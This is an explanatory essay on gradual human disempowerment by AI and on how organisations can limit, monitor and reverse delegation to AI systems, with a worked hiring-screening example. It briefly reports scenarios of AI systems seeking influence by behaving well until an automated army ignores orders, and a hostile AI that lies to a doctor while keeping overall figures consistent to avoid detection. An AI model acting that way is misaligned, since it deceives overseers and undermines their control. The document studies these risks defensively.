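The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a catastrophe that begins gradually. He expects machine learning to make institutions much better at achieving what they can measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints about crime. For a while, people notice when these proxy objectives go wrong and correct them. Eventually the systems become too complex for anyone to correct. Police forces then reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. Some systems may also learn to seek influence, and behave well because that earns them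 more of it, until one day an automated army ignores an order from military leaders.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. A delegate can gain at the principal's expense when the principal and rival delegates can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson expects such gains to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people who get twice as much from their delegates also lose about twice as much to them. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits. Economists usually model delegates as perfectly rational already, and they typically find that delegates' gains are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers.

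Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, gave examples of real child monarchs who were deposed. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. A king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was about ten when his chief administrator removed him after 36 days on the throne. Armstrong's examples show that Hanson's argument works only if courts or rivals can punish a delegate who goes too far. They don't show that clever advisers are more dangerous to weak rulers, since advisers deposed plenty of adults too.

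Delegating to AI could be easier in some ways and harder in others, judging by Hanson's list of what makes delegation difficult. Delegates gain more when they are hard to replace, but a company can easily replace a model if several vendors offer similar ones. Delegates also gain more when they can coordinate, and pricing programs have learned to avoid price wars without exchanging messages.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded in 2020 that the economic models transfer poorly to this question. Most assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take and that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and consulted specialists, but found only two papers that allowed the principal to reason less well than the delegate. Christiano told them he didn't think his scenario required unusually high agency costs. AI systems could make ordinary gains, save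 them and use them later to shape the future. The main loss would then lie outside the relation between principal and delegate, so agency costs wouldn't measure it.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose people own all the wealth in the world, wealth grows by 5% a year, and AI delegates keep 1% of people's wealth each year. Everyone reinvests everything. After 70 years,

people's wealth = (1.05 × 0.99)⁷⁰ ≈ 15 times what they started with

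people's share of all wealth = 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 49%

Most principals would give up 1% a year for this much growth, yet people would eventually own less than half of everything. If competition cut the delegates' gains to 0.1% a year, people would still own 93%. So the size of these gains, which Hanson and Christiano disagree about, matters even if people get richer in both cases.

The example also assumes that the delegates can keep what they gain. Software can't own property today, so the 1% would go to the companies that own the software, whose shareholders are mostly people. The 1% would then be lost to richer people rather than to machines.

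### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument, which doesn't require any machine to seek power. It has roughly four premises:

1. Firms, states and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI systems that do most things better or more cheaply than people will remove this need.
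3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people.
4. People who have lost their influence will find it hard to recover.

If all four premises are true, institutions will gradually stop serving people, even if every replacement seemed sensible at the time. We can call the tendency in the first premise implicit alignment, because it doesn't depend on good intentions. For example, a government that needs healthy workers has a reason to pay for clinics even if no minister cares about the patients.

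History supports this premise with one amendment, which is that being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, for example by striking, resigning or moving abroad. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the work of enslaved people, yet treated them with great cruelty. Some people also do well without being needed for their work. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But workers' taxes pay for much of this spending, and most workers expect to retire one day, so the treatment of pensioners is weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

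### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, rely on revenue from oil or minerals and need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments relying on taxes from AI would likewise lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar ones. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for growing oil wealth to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980, after governments had taken control of the oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in the late 1960s, and it remains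 one. It saves much of its oil income in a public fund and still taxes its citizens heavily.

People can live comfortably with little political influence, as many citizens of the Gulf monarchies do. They can't vote their rulers out, but many have secure public jobs and free or cheap health care. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have far fewer rights than citizens. Both states look after their citizens better, even though they need the citizens' work less. A state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might therefore keep them comfortable while ignoring their opinions.

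Comparing AI to oil revenue understates the danger of AI in one respect. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but sufficiently capable AI could also replace the soldiers, police and officials whom an oil-rich ruler still needs, and who may refuse orders.

In another respect, the comparison with oil may overstate the effect. Oil lies under particular countries, and whoever controls the wells controls the income. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies, by contrast, present AI as something every country can grow for itself. A country that rents its AI from a foreign company may collect little revenue from it, so its government would still need to tax its own people. Its problem would instead be dependence on the supplier.

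The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about voters. Such a tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make governments rely on revenue from AI, which is the situation the paper warns about. Paying the money directly to citizens would help only if later politicians kept paying. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, even though residents could vote.

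### How far competition would push

Institutions still depend heavily on people. Most American firms don't yet use AI in any business function. Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages, provide about half of tax revenue in OECD countries. The second premise is therefore a forecast about much more capable AI systems.

The third premise describes a pressure that already exists. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that human deliberation looks inefficient once a faster machine is available, so institutions rationally remove it. It argues that people then lose the means to contest decisions, and the change becomes irreversible. The pressure can reduce people's influence even where a person stays involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, expects workers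 to compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects people's values less well, important work will drift away from those values even though it is still credited to people.

Competition doesn't affect every institution equally. A call-centre company that keeps expensive staff may lose its clients, but the pressure on a welfare agency comes from its budget, which a parliament can increase.

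In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson (2025) objects that competition rewards replacing workers but not giving machines ownership. A shareholder can stay competitive by letting AI systems run the company and keeping the profits. If the machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. He expects power to become highly concentrated, but he doubts that everybody would lose it. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would want truthful advice about the danger, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement.

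Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment. The distinction between everyone losing power and most people losing it is useful, because a small group of owners might keep control even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about everyone else, such as call-centre workers who own no shares.

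Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson expects. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares today's shareholders to landowners during the Industrial Revolution. Landowners kept their land, but factories earned much higher returns and could expand while land couldn't, so industrialists who had started with less soon became richer. Shareholders could similarly keep everything they own and still become poorer relative to others if somebody else owns the most profitable new assets. Davidson answers that AI advisers could invest for them. This works for people who have savings and legal access to the best investments, but ordinary savers often can't buy shares in private companies.

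Kulveit, replying to Davidson, added that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name though the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. In the same way, people could remain the official owners of an economy they no longer direct. The example shows that someone can keep formal power after losing real power, but it's poor evidence that this happens unnoticed. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

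### Votes and representation

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that nobody should expect modern democratic states to control AI, because they were never set up to hold economic power to account. It uses the term "democracy fallacy" for the hope that people, who would still have the vote, could form a majority to tax the owners of AI or restrict its use.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave this view some empirical support in 2014. They examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests. Later work with the same data makes the result less dramatic. The middle class often got what it wanted, though perhaps because the rich wanted it too, since the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. Where they disagreed,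 the rich got their way only slightly more often (53% of the time).

This evidence also raises a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because it suggests that institutions served people unevenly even when the institutions needed them. In a discussion of GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objected that the argument never defines the control that people are supposed to lose. In a democracy today, a majority that wants a particular company to switch off a data centre can't reliably make it do so. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that he sees gradual disempowerment more as the continuation of an older trend than as a break. If he is right, people start with less influence than the first premise suggests, but they can still lose what they have.

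AI could also give people more influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests and warns them when a policy would harm them. People would probably benefit first in ordinary disputes. Few of UnitedHealth's patients reportedly appealed when it refused them care, though most who did won. A free assistant that could read the refusal letter and write the appeal might lead far more of them to appeal.

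A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks whether Kulveit and colleagues think that most people wouldn't get such a representative, or that having one wouldn't be enough. Kulveit's reply to Davidson suggests the second, because he expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution. If a welfare agency's system follows established procedures, the minister may just approve whatever it proposes. If it obeys the minister personally, the minister gains a power that officials used to limit by objecting. However well an AI advocate writes a claimant's appeal, the claimant still needs someone at the agency who is obliged to listen, and the law can create that obligation.

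Davidson's last objection is that the change would be gradual, so people could study the problems as they appear and correct them with the help of AI. He therefore sees less urgency than with a sudden takeover. Christiano was less hopeful in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system is powerful enough to stop them from changing course. Who is right depends on how soon reversal becomes difficult, which is easier to study in a single organisation than in a whole civilisation.

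### How one organisation becomes dependent

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) describe a pattern they call "failure by success". An agency delegates routine work to an AI system, gets good results, and delegates more. Meanwhile it cuts the staff who knew how to do the work, so by the time it wants to change or end the arrangement, it no longer can. Economists' standard model assumes that the principal can make the delegate a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but an agency that has lost its own expertise can't credibly threaten to end the arrangement.

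Skills can fade quickly even among people who keep their jobs. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the aid did cause it, a hospital that checked only the examinations done with AI would not have noticed.

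Dependence also changes what a vendor can charge. Suppose a welfare agency employs 200 caseworkers at a total cost of $14 million a year and replaces them with a program that costs $6 million. Five years later, going back would mean recruiting and training 200 people ($8 million), getting the case records out of the vendor's format ($4 million) and running both systems side by side for a year ($6 million), or $18 million in all. If the agency plans six years ahead and its only choices are the vendor and its own staff, then

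highest fee it will accept = yearly cost of staff + cost of reversal ÷ years planned

This gives 14 + 18/6 = $17 million a year. The program that saved $8 million a year could end up costing $3 million a year more than the caseworkers did, and the agency would still be right to keep it. A rival vendor would hold the fee down only if it could read the agency's records, so the agency's control over them may matter more than the price it first negotiated.

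Citizens seem to care about this once someone points it out. Wuttke and colleagues gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by officials or with AI. Descriptions of an efficient AI service raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that the government could no longer assess, reverse or challenge what the system did, trust and the sense of control both fell sharply. Participants were reacting to descriptions rather than to services they had used, but the result suggests that early satisfaction with a system is weak evidence that the public accepts the dependence it creates.

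Governments had the same difficulty with contractors before they had AI. In 2015 the British government handed the supervision of lower-risk offenders in England and Wales to outside companies, and in 2021, after poor results, it took the work back. It could do this partly because the companies employed thousands of trained people who could move to the public service, whereas if a program had done the work, there would have been no trained staff to transfer. But software makes it easier to switch from one machine to another. An agency can test in a weekend whether a rival's model decides last year's cases correctly, and if it runs an openly available model on its own computers, it can keep using the old version even if the developer goes bankrupt.

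An agency can prepare for a program failure by keeping some caseworkers in practice and listing former staff it could rehire. But such plans can fail together even if each looks sound. Suppose ten agencies use the same vendor, and each plans to recruit 200 experienced caseworkers if the program fails. If only 600 such people remain in the country, up to three agencies could carry out their plans at once. But if a fault in the vendor's program affected all ten, they would need a total of 2,000 at the same time.

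## Setting the limits of a delegation, with a worked example

An organisation can take work back more easily if it limited what it delegated. The right limits depend on the delegate and the decision, and the organisation can work out some of them with simple arithmetic.

### How much agreement a delegation needs

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) names three factors that determine whether a principal should delegate. Accuracy is how close the delegate's beliefs are to the truth, alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's, and reach is the range of choices it can access. The principal may be unsure about all three.

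Their main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, it is reasonable for a principal to delegate every possible decision only if she would share the delegate's preferences once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted. In the proof, if the two would disagree about even one pair of options, they could face a decision in which nothing else is at stake. The delegate would then choose the option she thinks is worse, so she shouldn't delegate that decision, and therefore shouldn't delegate all of them.

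Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. In an example adapted from the paper, a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and a farmer thinks rain is as likely as not. She could let a forecaster decide whether to buy. The forecaster is reliable but too cautious, always putting the chance of rain at 60% when it is going to rain and at 40% when it isn't. If tickets cost $50, the forecaster buys only before rain and makes an average of $25 a day, while the farmer would break even on her own. If they cost $90, neither would buy. At every price, she does at least as well by delegating.

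She still shouldn't let the forecaster decide on every possible bet. Suppose a bookmaker offers a $90 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but counts only on days when the forecaster says 60%. The farmer would accept, because she knows it will rain on those days and she'll make $10. The forecaster would refuse, believing the ticket is worth only $60. Different aims can cause the same trouble as different beliefs. A recruitment agency may be a good choice for finding staff, but a company wouldn't let it set its own fee, because the agency wants a high one.

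Reach can make up for imperfect alignment. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can face three gambles, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She declines the last, so she averages 0.67 if all three are equally likely. Bob can also face two better gambles, worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would do better by delegating to him. But reach can also do harm, because an AI agent with an email account can promise an applicant a salary, which a model that only scores applicants can't do.

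The theorem assumes that both sides always choose what they expect to be best by their own standards, which neither people nor language models do. Herrmann and colleagues think the problem is more difficult with real systems, whose aims are harder to read. Employers don't let any one employee decide everything either, so the result supports written limits for both human and AI delegates.

### What a grant of authority should specify

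*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that a grant of authority should define the delegate's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report and what evidence of competence it must provide before starting. The grant should also specify whether the delegate must follow fixed steps or may set its own intermediate goals, and what will count as proof that it has done the job.

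A principal should delegate a task only if somebody can check the result. If a task is too vague or too expensive to check, the principal should divide it into parts that are easier to check. Tasks that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, need tighter limits than easily undone ones, such as drafting it. A delegate that passes on part of the work should pass on only the permissions that part requires. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, the delegate should either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the principal.

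The paper is a proposal without experiments, and much of it relies on automated contracts and cryptographic proofs that few employers use. But an employer could write most of the terms on one page. For a call-centre company that wants a model to screen applicants, they might look like this:

| Term | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Role | Sort applicants for customer-service jobs into "interview" and "reject" |
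| Limits | No messages to applicants, no changes to the job requirements, no data beyond the application and the skills test |
| Evidence before starting | An error rate below 10% on a random sample of applicants, including some whom supervisors would have rejected |
| Reports | Weekly pass rates by site and by group, and notice of every update |
| Authority to stop it | One named manager, who doesn't need the vendor's consent |

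The sample has to be random because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, a delegate can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

### Screening 10,000 applicants

Suppose the company screens 10,000 applicants a year. Its supervisors misjudge 12% of them, and each mistake costs the company $200 on average. The model would misjudge 8%. Audits, which include rerunning the model on altered applications, would cost $20,000 a year. There is also a 2% chance each year of a systematic fault, such as an update that makes the model reject everyone who left an optional field blank. If nobody noticed for months, the empty posts and legal claims would cost $5 million.

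supervisors: 1,200 × $200 = $240,000

model, introduced all at once: 800 × $200 + $20,000 + 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $280,000

The model makes a third fewer mistakes but costs $40,000 more. Now suppose the company introduces it in stages. The model first screens a small random share of applicants while supervisors screen the rest, and its share grows only if the two sets of results look right. If the company finds a fault after a fifth of the damage, the fault costs $1 million instead of $5 million:

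model, introduced in stages: 800 × $200 + $20,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

Staging saves $80,000 a year, as much as the model's better accuracy does.

The company can measure the error rate fairly well. If it tests the model on 1,000 applications and finds 8% wrong, the true rate is probably between about 6.3% and 9.7%. Even at 9.7%, the staged total would be $234,000, still less than the supervisors cost. The model stops being worthwhile at 10%, so the terms set the limit there.

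The chance of a systematic fault is much harder to estimate, and it can reverse the result:

| Yearly chance of a fault | Model introduced all at once | Model introduced in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $230,000 | $190,000 |
| 2% | $280,000 | $200,000 |
| 6% | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| 10% | $680,000 | $280,000 |

The company would learn little from five years without a fault, because that would happen 90% of the time if the yearly chance of a fault were 2% and 59% of the time if it were 10%. The vendor's record with all its clients is better evidence. Four faults in 200 client-years would suggest a yearly chance of 2%, but clients that use the same model are exposed to the same faults, so the record contains less information than 200 independent years would.

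The company should compare the model with better human screening. Suppose a fixed set of questions would cut the supervisors' error rate to 11% and cost $10,000 a year, for a total of $230,000. The staged model is cheaper if the yearly chance of a fault is below 5%. The company should introduce the model in stages if the vendor's record supports a figure near 2%. If the vendor won't disclose its record, the company should give its supervisors the questions and delay introducing the model.

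The saving won't appear immediately. If supervisors still screen half of the applicants during the first year, ordinary mistakes will cost $200,000 and the company will roughly break even. Later updates can also introduce faults, so the company has to release those in stages too, or it will again risk the full $5 million.

The sum leaves out the recruiters' pay and the vendor's fee. It also assumes that supervisors never make a systematic mistake, which is too favorable to them given the Wells Fargo scandal. A 1% yearly chance of a human scandal costing $2 million would add $20,000 to their total. The sum also excludes the harm a wrong rejection does to the applicant, who may be screened by the same model at the next employer, and what the company would lose by becoming dependent on the vendor. If the company added an AI interview, it would also shift some of the burden of screening to applicants,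 as *Better Together* points out.

### Choosing the safeguards

The company could let the model advise and leave the decision to supervisors. This makes most sense if supervisors have information that the model lacks. In the two experiments in *Better Together*, applicants whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The differences were 17.5 and 20 percentage points, though the larger estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The benefit was greatest for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information. But supervisors would need time to review the advice. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones.

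An adviser can also make part of the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If a model shows a supervisor 20 of 200 applicants, it has rejected the other 180, even if the supervisor chooses freely among the 20. The company should therefore apply the limits for a decision-maker to any adviser that draws up a shortlist.

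A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the model makes fewer mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 12% and 8%, the company needs about 880 applicants in each group, or roughly nine weeks of applications. It must also follow up some of the rejected applicants in each group. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Are AI Interviews Better?*) that the recruitment firm in his experiment with Henkel now uses such trials to introduce its own AI systems. But a nine-week trial would probably miss a fault that arises once in fifty years, so it can't replace the other safeguards.

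A cap on authority protects against faults and hidden aims that no test has revealed. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI system is trying to help or harm. Suppose the doctor knows that 25% of all patients need a treatment, and treats a group only if at least half its members seem to need it. The system is allowed to report separately on one group, which contains 1% of patients. Even if it lies, its figures have to match the overall rate of 25%, so it can't claim that half of the other 99% need treatment, and it can cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1% of patients. The protection is weaker if about half of all patients need the treatment, because the system could then mislead the doctor about either the small group or the rest.

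The call-centre company could similarly allow the model to reject only the 2,000 applicants it scores lowest and leave the rest to supervisors. A cap is most useful when the company knows little about the model, and the company can raise it as the evidence improves. The cap also limits the benefit of a good model.

An appeal process can correct mistakes only for the applicants who use it. Two studies summarised in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found that applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed an AI system's decision to reject them. But an employer could get the same goodwill from a manager who confirms every rejection, so it should count how many decisions the reviews change.

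Insurance is worth buying if the company couldn't survive a fault. With staging, the expected yearly loss from faults is $20,000, so an insurer might charge $30,000. The company would then pay $10,000 a year more than its expected loss to avoid a sudden loss of $1 million. An insurer also has a reason to demand audits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegate put down a deposit that it forfeits if the work fails an agreed check. A deposit from the vendor would be a bond of the kind Jensen and Meckling described, and it would give the vendor a financial reason to find faults early.

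The last safeguard is a tested procedure for taking back control. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, didn't have one on 1 August 2012, when its faulty software, which contained no AI, began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. It sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that staff had no procedure for such an emergency and tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it had been working properly.

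The call-centre company could preserve its ability to return decisions to supervisors by permanently sending them a random 10% of applicants. At the error rates above, this would cause 40 extra mistakes a year, at a cost of $8,000. Supervisors would stay in practice, and the company could compare the model's results with theirs whenever the vendor updated the model. The company should also switch the model off for a day now and then to see whether supervisors can cope without it.

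### Signs that a delegation is going wrong

Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons for a principal to step in. The delegate may miss its targets, exceed its budget, fail a check or stop responding. Outside events, such as a security alert or a change in the task, can also be reasons. If the work is easy to undo, the principal can reassign it, but if it isn't, the delegate should stop until a person has looked at the problem. A rejection is hard to reverse once somebody else has the job, so the company could wait a week before sending rejection letters.

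Warnings do little good if nobody has to act on them. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, the firm's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The SEC, which regulates American share trading, found that Knight didn't act on them that day. The firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so they came with no deadline and nobody was responsible for responding to them.

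The company can set alarm thresholds in advance. If the model normally passes 30% of about 200 applicants a week, chance alone will almost never move the weekly figure outside a range of roughly 20% to 40%. An alarm set to go off outside that range would give a false alarm about once in seven years. If the company watched 20 independent measures, it would get a false alarm about every four months, which is probably tolerable. With hundreds of measures, staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

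The overall rate can look normal even when many individual decisions are wrong. In another example from Fudenberg and Liang, 40% of patients need a treatment. A hostile system reports that none of them needs it and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. The overall figure is still 40%, which matches the doctor's records, but the doctor treats only patients who don't need it. The company therefore has to check individual decisions as well as pass rates, and it can also use the follow-up of rejected applicants for this.

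Other signs appear in how people work with the model. Supervisors may approve its shortlists faster each month and never change them. Most appeals may succeed, as they reportedly did at UnitedHealth, without anyone asking why. People may also give the model new tasks that no one formally approved, such as ranking staff for promotion because it already ranks applicants. The company has waited too long to act if nobody left there can judge an application without the model's score.

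### Which terms people should face too

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) argues that much of the resistance to delegating to AI agents resembles earlier moral panics about novels and television, and that the usual rules of good delegation apply to AI agents too. His examples show what happens when organisations neglect those rules in delegating to people. Barings, a 230-year-old British bank, collapsed in 1995 because Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, which let him hide his losses. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that it struggled to find and fix problems, and the programme ran almost three years late.

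A cap on authority, separate checking and a route of appeal therefore also make sense for human delegates, and many already face them. Banks limit the loans an officer can approve alone, and a new employee's probation is a form of staged introduction. American brokers must block orders above set financial limits whether a person or a program places them. Employers measure results less consistently, and few would run a randomised trial before changing how supervisors interview, though the case for one is just as strong.

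Spinellis also thinks AI agents need tighter technical controls, because they work fast, can repeat one mistake thousands of times and are less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an absurd instruction. He would not delegate final responsibility for employment decisions to them. The screening case meets this condition if the named manager answers for the results, but not if the company uses the model's score as an excuse.

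Some terms suit machines better than people. An employer can record everything a model does and withdraw its authority in a second. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links constant algorithmic supervision of workers to stress and worse jobs, and employment law rightly makes dismissal slower. The company could instead have a colleague rescreen one in twenty of the applications each supervisor handles, without seeing the first result. This would be far less intrusive than constant monitoring and would also measure the noise in supervisors' decisions.
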